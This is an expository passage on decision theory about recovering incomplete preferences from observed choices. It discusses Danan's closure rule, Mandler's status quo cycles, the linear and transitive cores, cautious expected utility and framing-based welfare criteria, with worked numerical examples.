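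A real experimenter cannot offer an infinitely small bonus. If the ticket is worth $3 more to a subject than the book, a $5 bonus on the book will make her switch, just as it would if she were indifferent. Danan grants this, and notes that experimenters seldom use Savage's method and usually let subjects randomise or delegate the choice instead. He still thinks a small bonus would be an improvement, for example to check apparent violations of an axiom. If a pattern of choices disappears when the experimenter adds a few cents to the rejected options, ties may have produced it.

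### The closure rule

Danan's general result does without money. It needs only a notion of which options are close to which, and two assumptions about the agent's judgments in addition to completeness:

- Upper semicontinuity: if there are options arbitrarily close to a that she judges at least as good as b, then she also judges a itself at least as good as b.
- Strong upper nonsatiation: if a ≽ b, then there are options arbitrarily close to a that she judges strictly better than b.

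Ordinary nonsatiation requires only that every option has a slightly better one nearby. If her judgments are transitive, this implies the strong version, because whatever is better than a is also better than b. Danan states the strong version separately because he does not assume transitivity.

He proves that, under these assumptions, a ≽ b exactly when there are options arbitrarily close to a (possibly a itself) that the agent chooses over b. We can call this the "closure rule", because the closure of a set is the set together with everything arbitrarily close to it. The proof has two halves.

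1. *From judgment to choice.* Suppose a ≽ b. By nonsatiation, there are options arbitrarily close to a that she judges strictly better than b. By compatibility, she chooses them over b.
2. *From choice to judgment.* Suppose she chooses options arbitrarily close to a over b. By compatibility, she doesn't think b strictly better than any of them, so by completeness she judges each of them at least as good as b. Upper semicontinuity then gives a ≽ b.

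In the example, she chooses (2, 0) over (0, 2), so the rule gives (2, 0) ≽ (0, 2). She also chooses each of (0.01, 2) and (0.001, 2) over (2, 0), because their totals exceed 2. Bundles she chooses over (2, 0) come arbitrarily close to (0, 2), so the rule also gives (0, 2) ≽ (2, 0), and she is indifferent between the two. But she chooses (3, 0) over every bundle close enough to (0, 2), because those bundles have totals below 3, so she strictly prefers (3, 0) to (0, 2). Applying the rule to all pairs gives the preference for a larger x₁ + x₂.

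Each of the other two preferences violates an assumption. If she judged exactly as she chooses, she would prefer (0.01, 2), (0.001, 2) and so on to (2, 0), but prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2), which violates upper semicontinuity. If she were indifferent between all bundles, no bundle would be strictly better than another, which violates nonsatiation. A choice between bundles she is indifferent between thus shows up as a jump in behaviour, where an arbitrarily small change to the rejected bundle reverses the choice.

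The rule produces some relation from any set of choices, including choices that no preference of the assumed kind could explain. Danan's second theorem gives the conditions that behaviour must meet, and for forced choices, where behaviour has no ties, there are two. First, near every option there must be another that she would choose over it. Second, her behaviour must be upper archimedean, meaning that if she chooses a over b, then arbitrarily close to a there is an option that she would choose over everything sufficiently close to b. In the example, she chooses (2, 0) over (0, 2), and she would choose (2.01, 0) over every bundle near (0, 2) whose total is below 2.01. If either condition fails, no complete, upper semicontinuous and strongly upper nonsatiated preference is compatible with the choices. If both hold, exactly one is, and the closure rule finds it.

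To show that the archimedean condition is needed, Danan uses an agent who chooses between real numbers. She gives a rational number x the score x, gives an irrational number x the score −x, and chooses the higher score. She chooses 0 over −1. But irrational numbers very close to −1 have scores close to 1, so nothing near 0 beats all the numbers near −1. The closure rule makes −1 indifferent to every number from −1 to 1, and so wide a band of ties violates nonsatiation. (Danan writes that the rule makes every number indifferent to 0. This is not quite right, because 1 comes out strictly better than 0, but his conclusion stands.)

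The rule does not require choices to be transitive. Danan modifies the bundle example so that the agent chooses (2, 0) over (1, 1), (1, 1) over (0, 2), and (0, 2) over (2, 0). The rule still returns the preference for a larger total, under which the three bundles tie. Her tastes are transitive, and the cycle comes only from how she breaks ties.

### What fails without completeness

An agent with incomplete preferences might, like the consumer of beer and wine, rank one bundle at least as high as another only if it contains at least as much of both goods. Suppose that when she has to choose between bundles she cannot rank, she takes the one with the larger total, or the one with more of good 1 if the totals are equal.

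Her choices are the same as those of the agent who cares only about the total, for every pair of bundles. They are also compatible with her judgments, because a bundle with at least as much of both goods and more of one has a larger total. Her judgments are transitive, upper semicontinuous and strongly upper nonsatiated, so completeness is the only one of Danan's assumptions that she violates. The closure rule, which uses only choices, returns the same answer for both agents:

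| Bundles compared | She chooses | If she cares only about the total | If she requires at least as much of both | Closure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) strictly better | (3, 1) strictly better | (3, 1) strictly better |
| (3, 0) and (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) strictly better | Incomparable | (3, 0) strictly better |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 0) | Indifferent | Incomparable | Indifferent |

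The second half of the proof fails. When she chooses (3, 0) over (0, 2), the observer can still conclude that she doesn't strictly prefer (0, 2). But (3, 0) ≽ (0, 2) follows only if she ranks the two.

The first half did not use completeness, so the rule is still partly useful without it. Given compatibility and nonsatiation, the rule reports a ≽ b whenever she judges a at least as good as b, so if it does not report a ≽ b, the observer can be sure that she does not judge a at least as good as b. In the example, he learns that she never judges a bundle at least as good as one with a larger total. If he also assumes that she always prefers more of either good, her judgments must include all the comparisons of the agent who requires at least as much of both, and none beyond those of the agent who cares only about the total.

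Many preferences lie between these limits. Suppose she has a range of exchange rates between the goods, represented by all the utilities wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ with w from 1/3 to 2/3. The two utilities at the ends of this range add up to x₁ + x₂. If she strictly prefers one bundle to another, it has at least as much of both utilities and more of at least one, so its x₁ + x₂ is larger and she chooses it. The same argument works for a range from 0.49 to 0.51, or from 0.1 to 0.9. So even with a complete and error-free record of her choices, we can't tell whether she has a nearly definite exchange rate or hardly any view about it.

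The rule can even make a strict preference look like indifference. Let w run from 1/2 to 1. She then strictly prefers (2, 0) to (0, 2), because the two are level at w = 1/2 and (2, 0) is better at every higher w. Her choices are again compatible with her judgments. If the observer adds 0.01 of good 1 to (0, 2), it becomes slightly better than (2, 0) at w = 1/2 but stays much worse at w = 1. She can no longer rank the two, so she switches to the improved bundle, which has the larger total. The same happens with any smaller bonus, so an observer using Savage's argument would conclude that she is indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

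Money bonuses have the same problem. The woman choosing between a job with a higher salary and one with a shorter commute might judge the second job better only if it paid at least $4,000 a year more than it does, and worse only if it paid at least $2,000 less. At the current salaries she is undecided, and takes the first job. If the second employer raises its offer, she may switch at any raise up to $4,000 without going against her judgment. If she switches at $1,000, an observer who assumed completeness would report that the first job is worth exactly $1,000 more to her, but that figure would reflect only how she settles cases she cannot judge.

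Any preorder passes the compatibility test if all its strict preferences appear among the observed choices. Even the preorder that ranks no two different options passes, although nonsatiation excludes it. Orderly choices do not rule out incomplete preferences, since an agent can settle undecided cases by an orderly rule, as the two agents in the table show. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain a related finding, coherent arbitrariness, in which people's first valuation of a good is easy to shift but their later valuations are consistent with it.

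*Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of Mandler's book, gives one reason to take the incomplete interpretation seriously. In its example, two people are choosing a film, and each tells the other to decide because they are indifferent. The chapter argues that exact indifference should almost never occur under the textbook assumptions of continuity and a desire for more, because the bundles indifferent to a given one form only a thin curve, while unranked bundles can fill a whole region. So if people often have no strict preference, incompleteness is the better explanation. This argument is persuasive for goods that come in continuously varying amounts, but weaker for films, which don't. It also relies on people reporting that they have no strict preference, which forced choices do not record.

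To learn more, an observer must either assume more about how the agent chooses when she is undecided or collect richer data, such as a list of every option she would accept. In some models, the added assumptions are enough to recover a set of utilities.

### Letting the agent postpone

Danan's 2006 paper refers to his 2003 discussion paper, *A behavioral model of individual welfare*, for an analysis that allows incomplete judgments. In his dissertation, which he summarised in 2005, Danan changes the data by letting the agent postpone her choice. He links postponement to judgment by assuming that an agent is undecided between a and b if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing now to either of them. He calls this assumption "reflecting-then-acting".

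Ties are a problem here too, because someone who knows what she wants may be indifferent between choosing now and choosing later. Danan therefore attaches a small gain to committing now, applying the same idea as Savage's bonus. If she still postpones, she strictly prefers to wait. The two agents in the table should now behave differently. When offered (3, 0) or (0, 2), the agent who cares only about the total has no reason to forgo the gain, while the undecided agent may wait.

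The assumption can fail in both directions. A person with complete preferences has a reason to wait if she expects news about the options, such as whether the road to one of the jobs is about to close. An undecided person who doubts that more thought will help has no reason to wait. Postponement is evidence of indecision only if the observer can set these possibilities aside.

*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies a similar rule, under which an agent in doubt avoids committing herself and keeps her options open. The agent chooses between menus from which she will pick later. Under standard independence and continuity assumptions, even the slightest indecision implies that she never strictly prefers to remove options from a menu. So someone who prefers a menu without cake, because she fears she would give in and order it, cannot be undecided about anything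 if she satisfies those assumptions and follows the rule. That is hard to believe of a real person, so researchers who use postponement to detect indecision should be careful with subjects who worry about self-control.

### Intransitive choices from transitive tastes

Status quo choices offer another source of evidence. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that an agent whose tastes are transitive but incomplete can rationally make intransitive choices. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, restates the argument using two meanings of "preference". An agent's preferences can be incomplete if the word refers to her judgments of welfare, and intransitive over a sequence if it refers to her choices. She need not end up worse off in either case, because she can protect herself by keeping what she has unless someone offers her something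 unambiguously better.

Suppose the consumer of beer and wine, who ranks x above y but cannot rank z against either, follows Mandler's advice. If he holds y and someone offers z, he keeps y. If he holds z and someone offers x, he keeps z. Given a choice between x and y, he takes x. His choices form a cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. But he swaps a bundle only for one he strictly prefers, so by transitivity each new bundle is better than all those he held before, and nobody can lead him from x through z to y.

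An observer can learn a lot from this cycle if he assumes compatibility and transitive judgments, and knows that the consumer prefers x to y because x has more of both drinks.

- The consumer chose y over z, so he doesn't think z strictly better than y. If he judged y at least as good as z, then x would be strictly better than z, and he would not have kept z when someone offered x. So he cannot rank y and z.
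- He chose z over x, so he doesn't think x strictly better than z. If he judged z at least as good as x, then z would be strictly better than y, and he would not have kept y when someone offered z. So he cannot rank x and z either.

The observer has identified two incomparable pairs from choices and one strict preference that he knew in advance. He needs that strict preference because without one, as in Danan's cycle of three bundles with a total of two, indifference can explain all the choices. Although a cycle of this kind reveals incompleteness, preferences can be incomplete even without cycles, because an undecided agent may settle her choices by the total.

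The consumer chose y over z while holding y, and z over x while holding z, so his tastes may have changed with his holdings. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, reports that behavioural economists usually take this view, treating one person with different endowments as several distinct agents. He objects that many properties of preferences can then no longer be tested, and that nobody can say whether a decision made the person better or worse off. He instead proposes that the person has a single preference that is fixed but incomplete.

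The cycle by itself fits both views, but voluntary reversals could distinguish them. If tastes can change freely with holdings, a person might willingly swap y for z and later z back for y. Someone with a fixed incomplete preference who swaps only for strictly better bundles can never do this, since z would have to be both better and worse than y. Finding many such reversals would be evidence against Mandler's account.

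Refusals to trade can also reveal the range of exchange rates that forced choices conceal. The earlier agent, whose utilities are wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ with w from 1/3 to 2/3, might keep what she has whenever she is undecided. She would then demand at least two units of good 1 to give up a unit of good 2, because at w = 1/3 good 2 is worth twice as much. To gain a unit of good 2, she would give up at most half a unit of good 1, because at w = 2/3 good 2 is worth only half as much. Under forced choice, the same agent would appear to trade the goods one for one. Behavioural economists call the difference between these two rates the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Mandler derives this gap, along with the endowment effect (people demand more for a thing once they own it) and loss aversion, from agents who keep the status quo when they cannot judge.

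A complete preference can also produce such a gap if an indifference curve has a sharp corner at the agent's current bundle. *Marginal Utility Matters* offers a way to distinguish the two cases. Suppose that at every bundle, the set of bundles at least as good as it has a corner of at least some minimum size. Then, under mild conditions, the preference must be incomplete. An ordinary downward-sloping indifference curve can have corners in some places but not everywhere. So an experimenter should measure the two prices from many starting bundles. A gap that persists at all of them is evidence of incomplete preferences, provided that the agent refuses trades because she is undecided and not because trading is a nuisance.

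## Extracting an incomplete preference from a complete record of choices

Refused trades can show which pairs of options an agent cannot rank, but many records contain no status quo. The observer then has only a complete relation R, where x R y means that the agent at least sometimes takes x when offered x and y. To recover an incomplete preference from R, the observer has to discard some of its rankings. Economists have proposed several rules for this, and each recovers the agent's preference only if she chooses in a particular way between options she cannot rank.

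### An agent who might take either option

The task is easiest if the agent varies her choices when undecided and the observer sees every option she would accept. Suppose she accepts P over Q whenever at least one of her utilities gives P at least as high an expected value as Q. The agent in the three-prize example has utilities (1, t, 0) for a, b and c, with t from 0.2 to 0.8. If she must choose between b and a lottery that gives a with probability p and c otherwise, she always takes b when p is below 0.2, always takes the lottery when p is above 0.8, and accepts either in between. The observer can therefore identify her range of indecision directly from her choices.

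In other comparisons too, she always takes P over Q exactly when every utility gives P a strictly higher expected value, so the observer sees every shift of probability that raises all her expected utilities. Because at least one shift does so (from c to a, for example), adding the limits of these shifts gives the whole cone of favourable shifts. Under this assumption, pairwise choices identify the set of utilities as fully as her judgments would.

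But her choices are intransitive. She will choose a 30% chance of a over b, and b over a 70% chance of a, but never the 30% chance over the 70% chance.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares two models of an agent who considers several probability distributions. In Truman Bewley's model, she weakly prefers one prospect to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. In Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper's model, it only has to be at least as high under one of them. Preferences in Bewley's model are transitive but can be incomplete, while those in Lehrer and Teper's are complete but can be intransitive.

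Nakamura and Yanagita start from a class that contains both. Preferences in this class satisfy independence and continuity, but they must be complete only when no uncertain events are involved, and transitive only when one of the two comparisons holds in every state. An agent in this class has a collection of sets of beliefs, and weakly prefers f to g if all the beliefs in at least one set favour f. For example, an agent with three beliefs might follow the majority of them, in which case her sets are the three possible pairs of beliefs. She ranks every pair of prospects, but her rankings can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that an agent in the class has complete preferences exactly when her preferences can be described by a collection under which she weakly prefers f to g if either all the beliefs in at least one set favour f or every set contains a belief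 that favours f.

Even with these results, the observer cannot tell from the agent's choices which procedure she followed, because every preference in the class also has a second description. In it, she weakly prefers f to g if every set in a given collection contains a belief that favours f. For the majority agent, the same three pairs of beliefs serve both descriptions, since at least two of the three beliefs favour f exactly when every pair contains one that does.

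Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show that any reflexive preference over lotteries that satisfies independence has a related representation, with sets of utilities instead of beliefs. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) nevertheless states that nobody has modelled incomplete preferences with possible strict cycles in the independence-based form of the standard models, or tested such a model on data. The claim that nobody has modelled them this way seems too strong. For example, an agent might have five beliefs and weakly prefer f to g when at least four of them favour f. She satisfies independence, is undecided when her beliefs split three to two, and can have a cycle of five strict preferences. She belongs to the class that Nakamura and Yanagita start from.

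### Rankings that survive mixing

Many agents make choices that are complete and transitive but violate independence, and one can treat these violations as signs of indecision. The rule is to keep a ranking of P over Q only if it survives every mixture with a common third lottery. Formally, P ≽′ Q if, for every lottery S and every λ above 0 and at most 1,

λP + (1−λ)S R λQ + (1−λ)S.

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) calls ≽′ the linear core of R. This core is the largest part of R that satisfies independence, and economists often interpret it as the comparisons the agent is confident in making.

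In a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, 95 subjects chose between A, 3,000 for sure, and B, an 80% chance of 4,000. They also chose between C, a 25% chance of 3,000, and D, a 20% chance of 4,000. C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B, so independence allows a subject to choose either A and C or B and D. But 80% chose A over B, and more than half chose A and D. For someone who chose A and D, the linear core doesn't rank A against B or C against D.

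Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain such choices by a set of utilities and a cautious way of using them. The certainty equivalent c(P, v) is the sure amount that is worth as much as P under the utility v. The agent has a set W of increasing utilities over money, and values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent:

V(P) = inf c(P, v), over all v in W.

In their numerical example, W contains u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8. The certainty equivalents are:

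| Lottery | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The agent chooses A over B and D over C. Her two utilities rank each pair in opposite orders, so the linear core ranks neither pair.

The formula fits a record if and only if her choices are complete, transitive and continuous, she always prefers more money, and her choices satisfy negative certainty independence. This axiom requires that if she takes a lottery P over a sure amount x, she also takes P mixed with any third lottery over x mixed with that lottery in the same proportions. The axiom therefore allows her to switch away from a sure amount once mixing has removed its certainty, as the subjects who chose A and D did, but rules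 out the opposite switch, which would be choosing B and C.

The proof is short once one has the theorem of Dubra and colleagues on lotteries.

1. The linear core is reflexive, transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence. It therefore has an expected multi-utility representation, with some set W.
2. If she takes P over a sure amount x, the axiom implies that this choice survives all mixtures, so P ≽′ x. Conversely, every ranking in the linear core is also a choice. So she takes P over x exactly when every utility in W gives P a certainty equivalent of at least x.
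3. The largest sure amount that she would give up for P is therefore the lowest of its certainty equivalents.

Different sets of utilities can produce the same choices. Suppose W contains √x and x^0.8. The first always gives the lower certainty equivalent, so the second never affects the agent's choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that whenever all the utilities are powers of this kind, the agent chooses like an expected-utility maximiser with only the most risk-averse of them.

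The linear core gives the smallest set of utilities. Let W be any set that produces the choices through the formula. If every utility in W ranks P above Q, mixing both with the same lottery preserves that ranking, so the lowest certainty equivalent of the mixture with P is at least as high. Hence P ≽′ Q. The linear core thus contains every ranking shared by all utilities in W, so its own utilities generate a cone no larger than W's. Since those utilities also produce the choices, the smallest set is unique up to the cone it generates.

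The smallest set of utilities that explains an agent's choices may not be the set she actually has. If an agent has both √x and x^0.8 in mind, she values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25 under the first and about 42 under the second. When the alternative is a sure amount between 25 and 42, she is undecided and cautiously takes the money. √x alone explains all these choices, so the linear core is complete even though she is undecided between some options.

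*Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) introduced the mixing rule for beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and values each act at its lowest expected utility. A bet on rain pays 1 unit of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise, so she values it at 0.4 and chooses a sure 0.45 instead. Suppose each option is then mixed equally with a bet against rain. The mixture of the two bets pays 0.5 whether or not it rains. The mixture with the sure 0.45 pays 0.225 if it rains and 0.725 if it doesn't, so its lowest expected utility is 0.425, at a 0.6 probability of rain. She now chooses the mixture of the two bets, so her original preference for the sure 0.45 is not in the core. The same mixing reverses her choice of any sure amount between 0.4 and 0.6 over the bet on rain, which lets the observer recover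 her whole range of probabilities.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in the supplement to *Caution and Reference Effects*, use the same core and again represent it by a set of utilities. In each of these applications, the observer needs choices over all mixtures. To interpret the result as the agent's cognitive preference, he must also assume that her judgments satisfy independence, that her choices violate it only when she is undecided, and that her indecision always produces such violations.

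### Two relations joined by axioms

Gilboa and colleagues make the link between judgment and choice explicit. Their incomplete relation for judgments and their complete one for choices each satisfy standard axioms, and two further axioms connect them:

- Consistency: if the agent judges f at least as good as g, she takes f over g.
- Caution: if she does not judge f at least as good as some sure outcome x, she takes x over f.

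Under these axioms, one set of beliefs and one utility function explain both relations. The decision maker judges f at least as good as g if every belief in the set gives f at least as high an expected utility, and she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

The theory starts from both relations, but the complete one is enough to recover the incomplete one. Her choices reveal the lowest expected utility of every act. If a belief lies outside her set (taken as closed and convex), some act has a lower expected utility under that belief than under any belief in the set, so adding the belief would change a choice. Two different sets therefore cannot produce the same record. For an observer who is sure of Caution, a complete record of pairwise choices identifies a unique incomplete preference.

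Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show a parallel result for utilities. Every incomplete preference over money lotteries that satisfies the usual axioms has exactly one cautious completion, and the same utilities represent both. But the observer can't always recover the incomplete preference from its cautious completion, because the agent with √x and x^0.8 and the agent with √x alone have different judgments and the same completion.

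Caution is also a strong assumption. Suppose a second agent thinks that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7, and values an act at three quarters of its lowest expected utility plus one quarter of its highest. For any act that yields more utility in one state, the better state has a weight of 0.3 in the lowest expected utility and 0.7 in the highest. Her overall weight on that state is (0.75 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.7) = 0.4. The fully cautious agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 also gives the better state a weight of 0.4. The two agents therefore make the same choice from every pair of acts that depend on rain, although one is undecided over a range twice as wide. An observer who assumes Caution will report a range from 0.4 to 0.6 for both.

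*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) combines two relations under weaker axioms that need neither lotteries nor independence. The agent has an unobserved preorder ≽ of "sure" rankings. Her choices R must agree with these rankings and be strict wherever ≽ is strict. R must also be transitive with respect to ≽, meaning that she takes x over z whenever she takes x over y and is sure that y ≽ z, or is sure that x ≽ y and takes y over z.

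These axioms allow many answers and, like compatibility, never exclude the preorder that ranks no two different options. Nishimura and Ok therefore characterise the largest structure that explains the agent's choices, which is the one with the least indecision. This convention is sensible, but her choices don't show that she is as decisive as this structure implies.

### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, gives an explicit formula for extracting a preorder from any complete record of pairwise choices. If an agent chooses x on some occasions and y on others, he records a tie. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

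- if z R x, then z R y;
- if y R z, then x R z.

In other words, x must do at least as well as y against every third option and in the direct choice between the two. The resulting relation is always transitive, and it equals R if the choices are transitive.

Suppose the agent always takes x over y, y over z and z over x. The core doesn't rank x above y, because z beats x but not y. It doesn't rank y above x either, because she never takes y over x. The same holds for the other two pairs, so all three options are incomparable. Now suppose that x ties with y, y ties with z, and she always takes x over z. Despite the two ties, the core ranks x strictly above y, because x beats z while y only ties with it. It also ranks y strictly above z, because y ties with x while z loses to it.

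The second result makes sense if she cannot perceive small differences. Three wines may differ so slightly that she can tell the first from the third but neither from the second. The result makes less sense for the consumer of beer and wine, who ranks x (4 cans and 11 bottles) above y (3 and 10) but cannot rank z (20 and 6) against either. If he varies his choice whenever he is undecided, he always takes x over y, and z ties with both. The transitive core then puts z between x and y, a ranking he does not hold. If he instead keeps the status quo when undecided and produces Mandler's cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), the core drops every ranking, including his genuine preference for x over y.

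Nishimura and Ok's axioms give a better answer on the first of these records. They do not allow a strict sure ranking between two options that tie in R, so z cannot be strictly above y or below x. It also cannot be exactly as good as either, because x beats y while z ties with both. This leaves only x ≻ y, which is the consumer's actual judgment.

Adding options can also correct the transitive core. For example, we can add one bundle of 19 cans and 5 bottles and another of 3 cans and 9 bottles. The first ties with x but loses to z, so x no longer does at least as well as z against everything. The second ties with z but loses to y, so z no longer does at least as well as y against everything. The core now doesn't rank z against x or y, but it wrongly ranks x above the first added bundle.

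Such errors disappear if the record covers enough options. Suppose the agent accepts either of two options unless she judges the other strictly better, her judgments are a continuous preorder, and every option, except any that is worst of all, has worse options arbitrarily close to it. If she judges f at least as good as g, both conditions of the core hold by transitivity. If she doesn't, take an option k that is worse than g but very close to it. By continuity, she doesn't judge f at least as good as k either, so she would accept k over f. She would not accept k over g, because k is worse, so the core does not rank f at least as high as g. The core therefore matches her judgments exactly, and a set of utilities represents them.

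Nishimura himself has a different interpretation. He assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive true preference, and that mistakes distort her choices. If the core leaves a pair unranked, the observer has failed to infer her ranking, and she may well have one. He notes that one could read the core as the set of all complete preferences that might be hers. He defends the formula by showing that it is the only one with six properties:

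- It never infers a ranking that goes against the recorded choice.
- It keeps every recorded ranking that is not part of a cycle.
- Relabelling the options does not change the inference.
- Reversing all the choices reverses all the inferences.
- A ranking inferred from a larger set of options still follows from any smaller set that contains the pair.
- A ranking that follows from every set of three containing the pair follows overall.

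These properties are reasonable for someone correcting mistakes. The observer can interpret gaps in the core as incomparability only if he also assumes that undecided agents accept either option and has a varied enough menu.

*The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) combines this approach with the mixing rule. The rational core is the largest transitive part of the record that satisfies independence and coheres with the original choices. It applies even when choices violate both transitivity and independence, so the observer can use it where neither rule alone gives a preference of the usual kind. The judgments it attributes to the agent satisfy both axioms by construction.

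### Rankings that hold in every frame

When the observer sees the same pair under different conditions, such as different orders of presentation or wordings of the question, he can keep only the rankings that hold under all of them. In Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), x is unambiguously better than y if the agent never chooses y when x is also available. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) similarly collect the options that she would choose from a menu under at least one frame.

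This corrects the mistaken inference in Rubinstein and Salant's example of the unread job files. An observer who also sees which candidate the person takes when the pile is reversed infers no preference.

An observer can also recover a set of utilities from choices made in different frames. Suppose the agent who values bundles by wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, with w from 1/3 to 2/3, chooses as if w were 2/3 when she sees an advertisement for the first good, and as if w were 1/3 when she sees one for the second. She chooses (3, 0) over (0, 1) in both frames, so the observer keeps that ranking. Her choice between (3, 0) and (0, 2) depends on the advertisement, so he infers no ranking between them. The rankings that hold in both frames are exactly her judgments, and the two utilities she uses in those frames represent them.

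This works because the frames happen to move her to the ends of her range. If the advertisements only moved w between 0.45 and 0.55, she would take (3, 0) over (0, 2) both times, and the observer would wrongly infer that she prefers (3, 0). A frame can also move her outside her range. If a misleading label makes her ignore the second good, she will take (1, 0) over (0, 5), and the observer will discard her real preference for (0, 5).

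To treat the surviving rankings as judgments, the observer must therefore assume that the frames cover every way the chooser might settle an undecided case, and that none makes her act against her judgment. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion does not always discriminate between options, and suggest principled refinements. One would be to remove the misleading label, but the observer needs evidence from outside the choices to know that it misleads her.

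Nishimura notes that when the data contain only choices from pairs, Bernheim and Rangel's relation may not be transitive. If the agent chooses x over y, y over z and z over x in every frame, the relation includes all three rankings. It is transitive if her choices within each frame are complete and transitive, because the rankings common to several preorders form a preorder.

### Violations that are tastes

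Even a systematic violation of independence may reflect only a taste for certainty. Someone who takes 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, and then a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, may have no doubts about either decision. She may want to avoid the upset of losing a sure thing, while a small change in an already uncertain prize does not matter to her in the same way. Her preference is then complete but violates independence. The linear core still leaves both pairs unranked, just as it does for someone who hesitated over them and played safe.

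A different psychology can also produce the same record. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contrast their model with rank-dependent utility, in which, on the usual interpretation, the agent knows her utility function but distorts probabilities. Her linear core is also incomplete whenever her choices violate independence, but the set of utilities that represents it does not describe any doubt about what she wants. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say only that the agent in their own model acts *as if* she were unsure how to evaluate lotteries.

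The objection is less damaging to the formula as a model of behaviour. Negative certainty independence rules out some patterns of choice, so the cautious model makes predictions whether or not anybody is undecided. But an observer who wants to identify judgments needs a reason to think that the agent's judgments satisfy independence when her choices don't. Lederman argues against independence, and if he is right, the linear core may discard rankings that she holds on reflection.

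Cyclic choices raise the same question. Nishimura applies the transitive core to regret theory, in which an agent evaluates what she gets partly by what she would have got from the rejected option. The value of a prospect then depends on what it is paired with, and she may endorse every choice in a cycle. An observer who treats these choices as mistakes, or as signs of indecision, has to say that she should not care about regret.

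### An agent who averages her utilities

The opposite error is harder to guard against. Suppose the earlier agent with utilities (1, t, 0), where t runs from 0.2 to 0.8, always settles undecided cases by the middle function, (1, 0.5, 0). Like the agent who settled undecided cases by the total of two goods, she never chooses against her judgment. Her choices are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and do not depend on the frame.

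All four approaches then return the single utility (1, 0.5, 0):

- No mixture reverses any of her choices, so the linear core equals R.
- Consistency and Caution fit the record if her set of utilities has one member. In fact she violates Caution. She is undecided between b and a 60% chance of a, and takes the gamble. But the observer could see this only if he already knew that she was undecided.
- Her choices are transitive, so the transitive core equals R.
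- She uses the same average in every frame, so all her rankings survive.

The observer concludes that she values b exactly as much as a 50% chance of a, although she has no view on how b compares with any chance of a between 20% and 80%.

No formula that uses only these choices can fix this. Another agent could have (1, 0.5, 0) as her only utility and make the same choices from every pair of lotteries. The formula would return the same preference for both agents, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

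The example is plausible because averaging is an obvious way for a conflicted person to decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a similar point about learning a rule from someone's answers to forced choices. The single rule that best imitates her answers doesn't show where she is indifferent or conflicted between rules. Forced choices don't reveal the thresholds at which she starts to feel indifferent or conflicted. If an observer could also learn those thresholds, he could recover how she compares the rules themselves in the paper's perfectly separable models.

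An observer who cannot justify any one way of settling undecided cases can still report a range of possibilities. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) does this for the choices of a whole population. It gives each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so two alternatives can be non-comparable, and derives bounds on the distribution of these utilities. It also shows that an instrumental variable can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. Such a variable is unrelated to how people value the alternatives, so it could not change how many people chose each one if everyone had a strict ranking. The paper applies these methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

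## When incomparability and indifference cannot be told apart

A record of every option the agent would accept avoids much of this trouble. Suppose she accepts an option from a menu exactly when she strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. The agent who values b anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 then accepts both b and a 60% chance of a, even if she would always pick the same one when forced to choose. The observer no longer needs a theory of how she settles undecided cases, but he still can't always tell whether two options she accepts are tied or incomparable.

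To collect such a record, an experimenter has to let people choose more than one option. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) lets subjects do this and pays them less cash if they later take an item they had left out. He follows David Kreps, who reads a consumer's marking both x and y as saying, "I would be happy with either x or y". This describes a tie better than indecision, since an undecided person may be happy with neither. The assumption about an undecided person is only that she marks every option for which she sees no better alternative.

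### A weaker axiom for choices

The options the agent accepts from any menu depend only on her strict preferences. Two preorders with the same strict preferences therefore produce the same record, however many menus the observer adds. Pairs are enough to identify these strict preferences, because x ≻ y exactly when she accepts only x from the pair {x, y}.

The consumer of beer and wine, who ranks x above y but cannot rank z against either, produces such a record. He accepts only x from {x, y}, both options from {x, z} and from {y, z}, and x and z from {x, y, z}.

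These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard consistency condition for choices. The axiom says that if an agent accepts option a from some menu that contains option b, she must also accept a from every menu that contains a and from which she accepts b. The consumer accepts y when the only alternative is z, and he accepts z from the full menu. The axiom therefore requires him to accept y from the full menu too, but he rejects it because x is available.

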